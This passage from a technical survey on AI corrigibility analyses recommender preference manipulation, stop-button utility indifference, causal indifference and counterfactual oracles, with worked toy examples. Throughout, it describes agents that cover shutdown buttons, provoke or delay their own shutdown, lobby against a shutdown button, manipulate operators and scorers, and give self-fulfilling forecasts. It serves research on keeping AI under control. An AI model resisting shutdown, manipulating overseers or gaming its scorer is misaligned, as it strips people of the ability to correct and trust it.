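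This selection favours networks that have made their users more predictable. The researchers therefore changed the score used for selection, treating user preferences as the delicate variable and loyalty as ordinary state. For the fixed-state version, they calculated the score as if users still had their original preferences. For the policy baseline, they used the preferences users would have developed if the system had recommended articles at random. For the state baseline, they assumed each user's preference for their favourite type of article grows slightly at every step.

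Across 100 runs with different random seeds, all three versions reduced the drift in preferences compared with ordinary selection. The policy baseline did slightly better than the other two. Accuracy stayed about the same, loyalty changed as much as before, and training took less than 15% longer. But preferences still drifted under every version, and they drifted somewhat even when the system recommended articles at random.

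The experiment doesn't test what happens when the model is wrong. The simulator stores every user's preferences in a table, so the researchers could hold the right variable fixed. A real recommender might learn only to predict the next click from a history of posts and clicks. It would learn that people who have read one panda post click on all the later ones, but it would have no variable for the fondness for pandas that explains this. The researchers would then have nothing to hold fixed, and pandas would again score 2 against 0.97 for cats.

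Designers could try to build the missing variable. In *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) proposed a click predictor trained on users who had each seen only one post, so that the system's influence could not affect the data. Holtman agrees that this would work but objects that it discards most of the useful data. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) instead trained a model on users' past interactions to estimate their preferences and how these would change under a different recommender, which it did effectively in simulated experiments. The estimated preference shift without the system's interference could then serve as the baseline.

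### Harm with a perfect model

Preferences drift under random recommendations because they are unstable. In this simulation, showing users anything changes what they like, whether or not the system gains from the change. Accurate systems cause more drift than random ones because they show each user the same topics repeatedly. The effect is visible with Krueger and colleagues' method, which moves the networks between groups of users. Preferences drifted less at first, while the method slowed learning, and more later, once it had made the networks more accurate.

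A better world model would not solve this problem. Suppose the posts a person already finds most interesting are also the ones that would radicalise them. A system with a perfect model and a path-specific objective would still show those posts, because the person, as they are now, would click on them most.

The robot can fail in the same way. Suppose parking against the panel would save energy worth 0.5 but also block the button. With the signal held at its default probability, parking there scores 8.5, against 8 otherwise, so the robot blocks the button even though it understands exactly what will happen. The robot with the misplaced signal covers the button because it expects fewer stops, and would leave it alone if covers didn't work. Correcting the world model fixes that robot but not this one, which would park against the panel even if blocking the button didn't prevent stops.

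Replying to Armstrong and Gorman, Everitt agreed that an agent may still influence a variable over which it has no control incentive, and called this influence a side effect. Armstrong and Gorman answered that this term understates the danger. If the delicate variable and the utility share information, the agent can learn to behave just as if it were manipulating the variable on purpose.

One alternative is an impact measure, which penalises the agent for moving the variable away from a baseline. Carey points out that this gives the agent a control incentive over the variable, since the agent now has to keep the variable in place. That may be right for a designer who knows what the variable should be. But a recommender with this penalty might, for example, suppress other people's extremist posts to keep its users' opinions where they were. A path-specific objective would let those opinions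 change on their own.

For shutdown, Carey examines a different remedy, Taylor's proposal of causal indifference. The agent plans for two cases, one where the supervisor tells it to stop and one where the supervisor doesn't, as if it couldn't influence their probabilities. In the first case it earns reward only for stopping. Suppose the robot gives the instruction a probability of 0.2 and loses $k$ if it is still running afterwards. Leaving the button clear scores 8. The saved energy counts only in the case without an instruction, so parking against the panel scores $0.8 \times 10.5 - 0.2k = 8.4 - 0.2k$, and the robot leaves the button clear if $k$ is above 2. Carey proves that such an agent will follow shutdown instructions safely under further assumptions, including that its indifference is enough to keep the supervisor properly informed. The robot's model also has to represent the instruction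 separately from the stop and include the fact that parking there blocks the button. If the model omits that fact, the robot expects no penalty and parks against the panel.

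## Utility indifference

Utility indifference, an older design that causal indifference refines, uses a compensation term to make up for what the agent would lose in a shutdown. The compensation has to match the loss, and the agent's estimate of that loss depends on its world model.

### The compensation term

*Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) introduced the idea with a scenario in which someone has a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI if it turns against people. An ordinary AI planning to turn against people would first try to take control of the detonator. Armstrong proposed changing the utility function so that the AI values being blown up exactly as much as succeeding. The designer can do this without understanding the rest of the function.

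Take all the futures that share the same history up to the moment when someone either presses the button or doesn't. Let $E_1$ be the futures with a press and $E_0$ the futures without one. Let $U(E)$ be the average utility of a set of futures, weighted by the agent's probabilities. Futures without a press keep their old utility $u$. A future $\omega$ with a press gets the new utility

$$v(\omega) = u(\omega) - U(E_1) + U(E_0).$$

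The average over the futures with a press is now $U(E_0)$, the same as without one.

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, put this into a model with three steps. The agent takes an action $a_1$, observes whether someone has pressed the button, and takes a second action $a_2$. Its normal utility function is $U_N$, and a second function, $U_S$, rewards shutting down. The combined utility is

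$$U = \begin{cases} U_N & \text{if there is no press} \\ U_S + f(a_1) & \text{if there is a press,} \end{cases}$$

and the compensation term is

$$f(a_1) = \mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{no press};\, a_1] - \mathbb{E}[U_S \mid \text{press};\, a_1].$$

The term doesn't depend on the second action, so after a press the agent maximizes $U_S$ and shuts down. Each first action has expected utility $\mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{no press};\, a_1]$, whether or not a press follows.

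The robot with the stop button gets 10 for finishing its shift and 0 if the supervisor stops it, so its compensation for being stopped is 10. (A press counts here only if it stops the robot.) Leaving the button alone is then worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 10 = 10 and covering it is worth 9, so the robot leaves it alone. Without compensation, leaving it alone was worth 8, so the robot would have covered it.

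Soares and colleagues prove that, until it observes a button press, such an agent acts exactly like one that maximises $U_N$ and believes the button will never be pressed. *AI indifference through utility manipulation* advises against giving an agent that belief directly, because the agent would then believe impossible things and might work out that people had influenced its beliefs. It would still prefer not to be destroyed, so it might act to change those beliefs.

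The same technique can apply to changes in an agent's goal. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) describes an agent that pursues one utility function until an approved change and another afterwards, and gains nothing by blocking or hastening the change.

### Faults that remain with a perfect model

Soares and colleagues list five requirements for an agent with a shutdown button. The agent should shut down when the button is pressed, not prevent a press, not cause one, build other agents only if they also obey shutdown commands, and otherwise pursue its normal goal. Utility indifference fails some of these requirements even if the agent's world model is perfect.

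The agent has no motive to keep its shutdown mechanism working. Suppose the robot builds a helper, and giving the helper a stop function would lower the robot's utility by 0.1. If the supervisor presses the button and the helper keeps running, $U_S$ is −1,000. The compensation then rises to 10 + 1,000 = 1,010, so the robot still gets a total of 10 from a press. It therefore leaves out the stop function to avoid losing 0.1, and nobody can stop the helper. Arbital's *Utility indifference* traces this to the minus sign in front of $U_S$, because anything that makes a shutdown go worse raises the compensation by the same amount.

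The agent may also arrange for its button to be pressed after bad luck. In an example from Soares and colleagues, the agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it only watches, it expects 5. If it builds an arm that presses the button after tails, every future without a press has heads, so it expects 10.

*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2020) attributes part of the trouble with shutdown mechanisms to Soares and colleagues' choice to model the utility function as outside the world that the agent can change. Holtman's agent has its reward function inside that world and has an incentive to protect it. But the incentive has limits. In a simulated car factory, the agent gave up its compensation term in exchange for six extra cars, and then lobbied to delay the pressing of its shutdown button.

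A third fault appears when the system gains something by avoiding the shutdown button. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes an AI system with a 10% chance of a sign error in its reward function. The usual route to its goal passes through a state where people can shut it down, and the compensation equals the reward it would expect from that state onward. If going around this state gives slightly less reward, even the faulty system takes the usual route and lets people stop it. If going around gives slightly more, perhaps because the system can reuse the button's hardware, it avoids the state. In half of the cases with a faulty system, it then causes a loss of 50. This lowers the expected outcome by 2.5, and no other outcome is worth more than 2, so people would do better not to run the system at all.

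Carey calls this brittle. The robot that could park against the panel has the same problem, since parking there is worth 10.5 and leaving the button clear is worth 10. Holtman's simulated agent disabled or pressed its button when doing so raised production in that time step by 1%, and did neither when doing so lowered production by 1%.

Carey also considers compensating the system for whatever utility it could have gained by avoiding shutdown. This would make it exactly indifferent, but nothing would determine which action it took. If it broke every tie by deferring to a person, it would defer whenever it could be shut down and lose the autonomy that made it useful.

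Later work has not removed these difficulties. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward function can meet all five requirements across a broad class of environments in which agents can tamper with their reward. *The Veto Variable* (2026) still describes stable indifference to correction as an unsolved design problem.

### How exact the payment has to be

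Suppose an engineer gives the robot a fixed compensation $c$ when the supervisor stops it. Leaving the button alone is worth $8 + 0.2c$, so the robot covers the button if $c$ is below 5. Now suppose the robot can also raise a false alarm, at a loss of 1, that is certain to make the supervisor press the button. That plan is worth $c - 1$, which beats leaving the button alone if $c$ is above 11.25. Between 5 and 11.25, the robot leaves the button alone.

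To get the general rule, let $V$ be what the robot expects to earn if nobody stops it, $p$ the probability of a press, and $V + e$ the compensation, so that $e$ is the error. Leaving the button alone is worth

$$(1-p)V + p(V+e) = V + pe.$$

If covering the button costs $k$ and prevents every press, it is worth $V - k$. If provoking a certain press costs $k'$, it is worth $V + e - k'$. The robot leaves the button alone as long as

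$$-\frac{k}{p} \le e \le \frac{k'}{1-p}.$$

With both costs at 1 and $p = 0.2$, the compensation can be up to 5 too low or 1.25 too high. If both costs fall to 0.1, it can be only 0.5 too low or 0.125 too high, and if both costs are zero, it has to be exact. Soares and colleagues also note in a footnote that compensation close to the right value may be enough when manipulation has a high cost.

The safe range also changes with the probability of a press. A compensation of 7 is safe at the start of the shift, when leaving the button alone is worth 9.4. But if the robot then sees the supervisor walking towards the panel and raises its estimate of that probability to 0.9, leaving the button alone is worth only 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 7 = 7.3, so the robot covers it. Compensation that is too low can therefore be harmless on most days but lead the robot to cover the button when someone wants to stop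 it. When presses are very rare, even compensation that is far too low is harmless, and the danger comes from compensation that is too high.

Holtman's car factory simulation shows the effect of errors in both directions. The agent earns 2 for each petrol car until people decide to end petrol production and press a button. After that, it earns a set reward for each electric car. It can give up a tenth of a time step's production to lobby for an earlier or later press. The simulated agent did not lobby when the reward for each electric car was 2.0, but it lobbied to delay the press at 1.5 and to hasten it at 2.5.

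Overpayment can be more dangerous than it sounds. Soares and colleagues point out that an agent that can't reach its own button might do deliberate harm to make people press it. (Some researchers don't object to every agent that encourages its own shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) allows it when the agent's actions would otherwise lead to catastrophe.)

### Consistent beliefs and accurate beliefs

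In this rule, $V$ and $p$ are the robot's own estimates, and $e$ measures how far the compensation is from the robot's estimate, which may be wrong.

Suppose a finished shift is really worth only 4, because customers send most of the parcels back. The robot might not know this, and its compensation might not reflect it. The table gives the value the robot calculates for each plan, with a press probability of 0.2 and a penalty of 1 for either kind of interference.

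| Robot's value for a finished shift | Compensation | Leave the button | Cover it | Provoke a press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| 10 | 4 | 8.8 | 9 | 3 |
| 4 | 10 | 5.2 | 3 | 9 |

A robot that values the shift at 10, when its true value is 4, still leaves the button alone if its compensation for being stopped is also 10. If engineers correct the compensation to 4 but not the robot's own estimate, the robot covers the button. If the robot learns the true value while the compensation stays at 10, it accepts a loss to get itself stopped.

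When the plan and the compensation come from the same model, its errors cancel. Whatever value $\hat V$ the model gives to a finished shift, and whatever probability it gives to a button press, leaving the button uncovered is worth $\hat V$ and covering it is worth $\hat V - 1$. Indifference therefore requires the two estimates to agree, but neither has to be true. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) recommends carrying out all of these methods in the agent's estimated model when that model differs from the true one.

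The two estimates can easily differ. An engineer might set the compensation in advance, before anyone knows how the shift will go. Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent that starts out indifferent and then wins the lottery. If a bonus raises the value of the robot's shift to 16 and its compensation stays at 10, leaving the button uncovered is worth 14.8, while covering it is worth 15. An engineer might also give the robot two separate models by training one network to predict the results of actions and another to estimate the compensation.

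When manipulation is easy, a very small disagreement is enough to cause it. Armstrong and O'Rourke describe a robot that hands out wristbands to adults at the door of a concert and later sells drinks to anyone wearing one. It earns 1 for each sale. People check 1% of the guests after the robot has dealt with them, fix any mistake and fine the robot 1 for it. Two thirds of the guests who look under age are under age. Without any correction, the robot gives everyone a wristband, because it can then sell more drinks.

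Armstrong and O'Rourke's remedy is a compensation term at the moment when the robot changes jobs. It cancels whatever the robot expects to earn later from extra wristbands, so the robot gives them only to guests who look old enough. Suppose, however, that a separate model supplies the term and underestimates the value of a sale by $e$. If a guest looks too young, giving the wristband has an expected fine of 2/300, and refusing it has one of 1/300. The guest ends up with a wristband in 298 of 300 cases if the robot gives one, and in 1 of 300 if it doesn't. The robot therefore goes back to giving everyone a wristband if

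$$\frac{298e}{300} - \frac{2}{300} > \frac{e}{300} - \frac{1}{300},$$

which means that $e$ is above 1/297, or about a third of 1% of the value of a sale.

Consistency protects only the agent's indifference to the press. The agent still makes its other plans with a faulty model, and Holtman warns that it will tend to choose plans whose value the model overestimates. Holtman recommends reducing the predicted utility of an action when its outcome is uncertain. The same reduction has to apply to the compensation. If it lowered the value of a finished shift from 10 to 7 but left the compensation at 10, the robot would value leaving the button alone at 7.6 and provoking a press at 9.

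### Errors about the compensated event

Even when one model serves both purposes, the compensating term has to depend on the event that actually stops the agent. This can fail if the model omits that event, merges it with another, or misplaces it.

If a model has no variable for the press, it assigns the press no probability, and $\mathbb{E}[U_S \mid \text{press}]$ is undefined because calculating it means dividing zero by zero. Armstrong warned in 2010 that an AI could run into this problem if it worked out that one outcome was impossible. The result would depend on how engineers had written the program. Partly for this reason, he preferred to tie the compensation to something like a quantum measurement, whose outcome stays uncertain.

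Because of the omission, the robot that has learned only its average reward also leaves the compensation out of its plans until it has received it after real stops. Suppose engineers lock the cover away and, after each real stop, give the robot a reward equal to its current estimate for a shift with the button uncovered, which starts at 8. Compensation of 8 raises the average to 8 + 0.2 × 8 = 9.6, which is more than the 9 from covering the button. Compensation of 9.6 raises it to 9.92, and the average approaches 10 as this repeats.

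Omission is harmless if the robot's model contains no stops of any kind. The robot then assigns a value of 10 to leaving the button uncovered and 9 to covering it, as an indifferent robot with a perfect model does. A separate mechanism would have to shut it down, though, because the robot has no plan for responding to a press.

When an agent's model merges two events, the agent can expect compensation for events that the designer never meant to cover. Armstrong and O'Rourke define an event by how likely it is to have happened in each complete history, so two events that a model can't tell apart count as the same event. Suppose that, on shifts without a press, the power fails one time in ten and stops the robot. A backup battery prevents this but lowers the robot's utility by 0.5. A robot with separate variables for presses and power failures expects a utility of 9 without the battery and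 9.5 with it, so it installs the battery. If its model has a single variable for both kinds of stop, the robot expects compensation for power failures too. It then expects 10 without the battery and 9.5 with it, so it doesn't install the battery.

This robot doesn't resist its supervisor, but it can become reckless. If the merged variable also includes breakdowns, the robot will take a wet shortcut that saves 0.1, even if the shortcut breaks it half the time, because it expects full compensation for every breakdown.

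Armstrong proved that another kind of merging is harmless. If an AI can't yet distinguish two histories that lead up to the event, it can calculate one correction for both and refine it later. The proof requires the event to have the same probability in both histories.

With misplacement, the outcome depends on whether presses and stops are still correlated in the model. The robot described earlier thinks that the supervisor's walk to the panel stops it and that the press has no effect. In its model, the walk and the press always occur together, so a shift without a press is also a shift without a walk. It expects 10 from such a shift if it leaves the button alone and 9 if it covers the button. The compensation term therefore works, even though the model has the wrong cause for the stop. A path-specific objective that held the press fixed would fail here.

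The compensation term tolerates this mistake because it uses ordinary conditional probabilities, which also let the agent with the coin gain from pressing its own button after tails. Soares and colleagues suggest that counterfactual reasoning might fix the coin problem. But if the term used the value of a shift in which something prevented the press and nothing else changed, the robot that blames the walk would get 8 for leaving the button and 9 for covering it.

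Conditional probabilities don't help if the model treats presses and stops as unrelated. Suppose the motors cut out before the robot can record the stop signal. The robot then records faults without signals and learns that leaving the panel bare leads to faults on 20% of shifts. The software compensates the robot for signals but not for faults. Even on shifts without a signal, the robot expects 8 with the panel bare and 9 with it covered, so it covers the button.

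The robot might instead record some of the signals. If its model attributes a share $w$ of the stops to faults and the rest to signals, and the two never occur on the same shift, leaving the button is worth

$$\frac{8}{0.8 + 0.2w}.$$

This falls below 9 once $w$ exceeds about 0.44. For the path-specific objective, the limit was one half.

A more recent design, from *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025), replaces the compensating reward on shutdown with an option to refuse a shutdown or a change of goal without penalty. The design still depends on what the agent believes would stop it. The agent's reward for each action is the value it predicts the action would have under the original goal if it refused, plus a small bonus for accepting. With an accurate model, the robot values leaving the button at 10 and covering it at 9, so it leaves the button alone, and the bonus makes it accept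 the shutdown. The robot that blames faults for shutdowns doesn't believe that refusing would keep it running. It values leaving the button at 8 and covering it at 9, so it covers the button. Shutdown commands can then no longer reach it, but it still receives the bonus for accepting them.

### Conditions for a safe shutdown

In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) work out what else must be true for utility indifference to keep people in control. In their model, the agent makes a decision, a person then requests a shutdown or doesn't, and the agent makes a second decision. They call the person vigilant if that person requests a shutdown whenever letting the agent continue would be worse than stopping it.

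Carey and Everitt state the four conditions of their Proposition 16 for a single model that describes both the world and the agent's expectations. If the agent plans with its own model, three of the conditions depend on its beliefs. In the table, a "best first decision" is one that maximises the expected normal utility given that no request comes.

| Condition | What it requires | Does it depend on the agent's beliefs? |
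|---|---|---|
| Vigilance | After every best first decision, the person is vigilant | Yes, because they determine which first decisions are best |
| Ability to obey | After every best first decision, the agent can still shut down whenever the person requests it | Yes, for the same reason |
| Both instructions possible | Whatever the agent does, a request and the absence of one both have some probability | Yes, since the agent uses these probabilities to calculate the compensation |
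| Harmless shutdown | Whatever the agent does, shutting it down would not leave the person worse off than a neutral outcome, on average | No |

If all four hold, and the penalty for failing to shut down after a request is large enough, the agent obeys every request it receives and the person remains vigilant. Carey and Everitt call this weak shutdown instructability. It is weak because the agent might still disobey in situations that don't arise under its policy.

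The size of the penalty matters when the robot isn't sure what its supervisor said. Suppose it hears a garbled message and assigns probability $r$ to the message being a request to stop. If continuing adds 10 to the robot's utility when there was no request and subtracts a penalty $k$ when there was one, the robot stops only if $kr > 10(1-r)$. At $r = 0.5$, any penalty above 10 makes it stop. If a poor model of the supervisor's speech lowers $r$ to 0.01, the penalty has to be above 990.

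Vigilance can fail even when the agent's beliefs are accurate. In one of Carey and Everitt's examples, an AI system gains a little normal reward by manipulating its operator. The operator wants to shut it down half the time, but manipulation sometimes stops them from asking. The system is indifferent to whether the operator asks, so it manipulates them for the extra reward and then obeys whatever instruction it gets. The operator's expected utility is −1/4, compared with 0 if the system had simply shut down. Causal indifference fails in this example too.

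The requirement that the robot be able to obey is stricter for utility indifference than for causal indifference, which needs only some policy that would obey. If the robot could cover its button without losing any utility, covering it and leaving it alone would both be best first decisions. The requirement would then not be met, because the robot could not obey after covering the button, even though a robot that happened to leave it alone would be safe.

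When covering the button lowers utility by 1, a designer who checks this condition on an accurate diagram finds that the single best first decision is to leave the button alone, which scores 10 against 9 for covering it, and that the robot can still obey afterwards. For the robot that attributes its stops to faults, the single best first decision is to cover the button, which scores 9 against 8 for leaving it alone. Pressing the button then won't stop the robot, even if the supervisor presses it at the right moment.

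## Counterfactual oracles

An oracle only answers questions, so it has no button to cover. Its answers can still influence the world, because people who read them may act differently, and that can change whether the answers turn out to be right. A counterfactual oracle is meant to have nothing to gain from this influence.

### Predictions that make themselves true

Suppose engineers publish an oracle's forecasts of share prices and reward it for accuracy. Everitt and colleagues describe an oracle that predicts a company's shares will be worthless within a week. If enough investors trust the forecast, the company quickly goes bankrupt and the oracle earns full reward. Holtman points out that someone who asks about future risks usually wants a warning that leads people to prevent the predicted harm.

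Proper scoring rules don't remove the problem. They give forecasters their best expected score for reporting what they expect, but only if the forecast can't influence the outcome. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) show in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that when the forecast can influence the outcome, the answer with the best expected score generally differs from what the forecaster expects to happen.

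### Reward only for hidden answers

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) make the pessimistic assumption that at least one of the oracle's possible answers would lead people to release it, and that release would bring it the maximum possible reward. An ordinary reward-maximising oracle would give that answer. Engineers could shut the oracle down every time before anyone read its answer, but then it would never receive any reward and would have no reason to answer well.

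Their design therefore scores a small, random share of the answers. Let $F$ be the quantity in question, such as a share price in three months' time, and let $o$ be the oracle's answer. Most of the time, the oracle shuts down with a reward of 0, and only then do people read the answer. In an erasure event $E$, nobody ever reads it. An automatic system stores the answer, waits for the true value of $F$ and pays a score $S(F,o)$. With $I_E$ equal to 1 in an erasure event and 0 otherwise, the reward is

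$$R = I_E\,S(F,o).$$

A designer can build a proper scoring rule from any strictly convex function $g$, which is a function whose graph curves upwards everywhere:

$$S_g(F,o) = g(o) + (F-o)\,g'(o).$$

The score is the height, at $F$, of the tangent to the graph of $g$ at $o$. If the oracle expects $F$ to average $m$ in an erasure event, its expected score in that event is the height of the tangent at $m$. The tangent lies below the graph except at $o$, so the expected score is highest when $o = m$. Choosing $g(o) = o^2$ gives $F^2 - (F-o)^2$, which rewards a small squared error.

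The oracle's expected reward is $P(E)\,\mathbb{E}[S(F,o) \mid E]$. A random draw decides whether there is an erasure, so the answer doesn't change $P(E)$. Nobody reads an erased answer, so the answer doesn't change $F$ either. The best answer is therefore

$$o = \mathbb{E}[F \mid E],$$

the value the oracle expects if nobody reads what it wrote. An answer that would trick people into releasing the oracle reaches them only after the reward is fixed at 0.

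The automatic system must also be able to find out what $F$ was. If people ask whether a medical treatment will work, the oracle has a reason to answer well only if someone tests the treatment after an erasure.

A planning oracle gives this answer only if its world model connects reward to erasure and contains no path from an erased answer to $F$.

### Twenty-six companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design on 26 fictional companies. Company $i$ makes a profit of $26 - i$ if nobody reads the forecast, so profits run from 25 down to 0. If investors and customers read it, the company makes 70% of that amount plus 60% of the oracle's prediction. A company that would have earned 6 therefore earns 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8 when the oracle publishes a forecast of 6.

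The oracle was a neural network with one hidden layer of 128 units. Its only input was a code for the company, and it learned only from erased episodes. Its squared error fell to zero in those episodes but not in the others. It had learned to forecast the profit a company would make if nobody read the forecast, and publishing that forecast raises the real profit by 30%. Averaged over the 26 companies, that difference implies a squared error of about 19.

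### When the oracle expects readers

A planning oracle could make a different mistake. Suppose that, in its model, people have read a scored answer with probability $w$, when the true probability is 0. For a company that earns $p$ unread, the oracle expects a squared error of

$$(1-w)(p-o)^2 + w(0.7p + 0.6o - o)^2.$$

The second bracket simplifies to $0.7p - 0.4o$. At the best answer, the derivative with respect to $o$ is zero, which gives

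$$(1-w)(p-o) + 0.4w(0.7p - 0.4o) = 0.$$

Collecting the terms in $p$ and $o$ gives

$$o = p\,\frac{1-0.72w}{1-0.84w}.$$

For the company that earns 6 unread, the results are:

| Weight $w$ on having readers | Oracle's best answer | Profit after people read it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 7.8 |
| 0.1 | 6.08 | 7.85 |
| 0.5 | 6.62 | 8.17 |
| 0.9 | 8.66 | 9.39 |
| 0.99 | 10.23 | 10.34 |
| 1 | 10.5 | 10.5 |

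Small errors in $w$ have little effect on the answer. When the oracle raises its answer by 1, the difference between the answer and the unread profit changes by 1. The difference between the answer and the profit with readers changes by only 0.4, because that profit also rises, by 0.6. The squared error therefore depends mostly on the unread case until $w$ is close to 1. At $w = 0.5$ the oracle answers 6.62 even though its own model predicts an average profit of 7.09, which is also an example of the gap that Oesterheld and colleagues describe.

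The table shows that the oracle's published forecasts get more accurate as its model gets worse, and at $w = 1$ they are exactly right. Someone who judged oracles by their public record would therefore choose the one whose safety design had failed completely.

A more drastic self-fulfilling prophecy requires a larger error in the oracle's world model. Suppose a share will be worth 100 on average, with a standard deviation of 20, and a forecast of 100 wouldn't affect its value. That forecast has an expected squared error of 400. A forecast of 0 would bankrupt the company if people read it, so its error would be zero, but if nobody read it, its expected squared error would be 100² + 20² = 10,400. The oracle therefore predicts 0 only if $w$ is above about 0.96. A forecast of 110 might lead traders to hold the price at exactly 110 if they read it, and if nobody read it, its expected squared error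 would be only 10² + 20² = 500. The oracle prefers that forecast to the honest forecast of 100 once $w$ is above 0.2.

Merging can produce a high $w$. Suppose the oracle's model learns from all past episodes how profits respond to forecasts, but has no separate variable for whether an episode was an erasure. If one episode in 100 is an erasure, the model behaves as if $w$ were 0.99, and the oracle answers 10.23. Misplacement can raise $w$ to 1, for example if the model includes erasure but treats it as blanking a public screen while traders still get the answer through a data feed.

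An omission from the oracle's model can be harmless. If the model includes no reaction to the oracle's answers, with or without erasure, the oracle gives the intended answer of 6.

### Rare erasures

The frequency of erasures matters for an oracle that has to learn, though it wouldn't for one with an accurate model and perfect optimisation. Operators have a reason to keep erasures rare, because each one deprives someone of an answer they wanted. An oracle that answers one question a day, with 1% of its answers erased, gets about four scored answers a year. A model also reduces its prediction loss very little by representing erasures that almost never happen, as with rare presses of the robot's stop button.

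Other explanations also become plausible when an event is very rare. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) examines how people could get safe predictions from language models by specifying the circumstances to predict. It considers asking for a world in which people ignored the model's output. Since people seldom ignore a powerful predictor, the model might predict that a deceptive AI had already taken over. A more believable premise is that people committed in advance to ignore the output if a random number generator produced a certain number. Even then, the model may give weight to the possibility that someone rigged the generator.

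Suppose an oracle estimates a 1 in 100,000 chance that a hostile AI has rigged the generator to force an erasure. If genuine erasures happen once in 1,000 questions, the chance that a given erasure is rigged is about 1%. If they happen once in a million questions, the chance is about 91%, and $\mathbb{E}[F \mid E]$ would mostly describe a world in which a hostile AI controls the generator.

### A second oracle

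Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against responding to an erasure by asking another oracle the same question. If people read an answer of 6 from the second oracle, the company earns 7.8, so 7.8 becomes the first oracle's best answer. The people asking wanted $\mathbb{E}[F \mid E_1, E_2]$, the value when nobody reads either answer, which is still 6.

This can happen without anyone asking twice. Suppose two firms run counterfactual oracles with independent erasures, and investors respond the same way to whichever forecast they can see. When one oracle's answer is erased, the other's is almost always public. If the first oracle forecasts 6, the second learns that the company earns 7.8. The first then learns to forecast 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 7.8 = 8.88, and both forecasts rise towards 10.5. Both oracles may have accurate models and no incentive to influence anyone, yet together they reach the self-fulfilling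 forecast. The firms could prevent this by using the same random numbers, so that their erasures coincide.

Hiding every answer may still not be enough, because other AI systems could predict a hidden answer and act on it. *Conditioning Predictive Models* therefore concludes that the premise probably has to exclude every powerful AI system from the predicted world.

### The automatic scorer

In an erasure event, only the automatic scorer receives the answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke's argument depends on the oracle being unable to manipulate that scorer. Suppose a certain malformed answer crashes the scoring program and makes it record a perfect score. If the oracle's model includes this bug, the oracle gives the malformed answer to every question, since it can't tell in advance which answers will be scored. Otherwise, it answers honestly. As with Holtman's paperclip counter, a more accurate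 model makes this system worse.

### Erasure only in the planning model

Holtman moves the erasure from the real world to the planning model, where the oracle searches for its best answer. The oracle can only display text on a screen, and in the planning model people always see a blank screen. The oracle chooses the text that best describes what happens next in that model, and the screen then shows this text to people in the real world.

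This version never withholds an answer, and the oracle doesn't need a correct belief about how often people read scored answers. The designer sets $w$ to 0 by blanking the screen. The model is also unlikely to omit the screen, because displaying text is the oracle's own action.

But the planning model still has to predict what people do when they see a blank screen, and the real records contain no such cases. Suppose the oracle starts by publishing the correct unread profit for every company. Every record then shows a profit 1.3 times the forecast. A model trained on these records could attribute the extra 30% to the companies themselves instead of to people reading the forecasts. It would then predict that a company with an unread profit of 6 would earn 7.8 even with a blank screen. The oracle would publish 7.8, and the company would earn 8.88. If engineers keep retraining the model on the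 latest records, the forecasts climb towards 10.5 again, even though the planning model assumes that nobody reads them.

Holtman interprets Armstrong and O'Rourke's real erasures as a kind of exploration that supplies the missing data. Such data is easier to get from past occasions when the screen showed the answer to a different question. These occasions are usable only if the two questions are unrelated, so that the answer revealed nothing about the current question and people were in much the same position as if the screen had been blank. A published forecast of the oil price, for example, can't substitute for a blank screen when the question is about an airline's profit.

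Holtman's design doesn't solve the problem of the second oracle either. If the people in the planning model usually respond to a blank screen by consulting another oracle, the answer describes what happens after they do.

### Training only on erased episodes

One reply to these worries about beliefs is that a counterfactual oracle doesn't need any beliefs about erasure. *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (Wei Dai, 2019) treats the design as ordinary supervised learning, in which a system learns to match given labels. The oracle's answers must not influence the labels, training must continue while the oracle is in use, and engineers must choose the training episodes at random.

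The mathematics supports this reply. If a network with parameters $\theta$ gives the answer $f_\theta$ and the label is $y$, training on squared error moves the parameters against the gradient

$$2(f_\theta - y)\,\nabla_\theta f_\theta.$$

This update has no term for the effect of the answer on $y$, so it never favours an answer because that answer changes the outcome. The network in the company experiment learned the right forecasts even though it had no variable for erasures or investors.

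Such a network depends on whether the erasures are real. Suppose people have in fact read a share $w$ of the answers used for training. The average label is then $(1-w)p + w(0.7p+0.6o)$, and training settles where the answer equals this average:

$$o = p\,\frac{1-0.3w}{1-0.6w}.$$

If half the answers leak, the supervised network forecasts 7.29 for the company that earns 6 when the forecast is unread. A planning oracle that believed half the answers leak would forecast 6.62. False beliefs about leaks don't affect the supervised network, but actual leaks distort its forecast more than they would the planning oracle's, because training keeps moving the forecast towards profits that rise with it.

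The reply also depends on how the trained network generalises. A large network that can model investors' behaviour could learn to forecast either what would happen if nobody read its answer or what will really happen. Everitt and colleagues expect a supervised system to keep acting as if its answers had no effect, even when people use them. *Conditioning Predictive Models* gives a reason to doubt this. The historical text used to train a language model contains no cases where the model's own predictions influenced the data, and none where they should have but didn't, so training doesn't favour either kind of forecast.

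Random erasures supply those missing cases. If the draw takes place after the oracle answers, the oracle can't give one forecast for erased episodes and another for the rest. With 1% of episodes erased, a network that forecast what would really happen would answer about 10.4 for the company that earns 6 when no one reads the forecast. That answer would be off by 4.4 in every erased episode, and training would correct it. Wei Dai quotes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano's argument that if the learner can't predict the draw, there can be no noticeable difference between the episodes it trains on and the rest.

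This makes the supervised version considerably stronger than training on old records, but only while the erasures continue and cover every kind of question. If operators never erase forecasts for their largest clients, training never corrects how the network answers those questions. The company experiment can't show how a more capable network would answer them, because the network it tested received only a company code.

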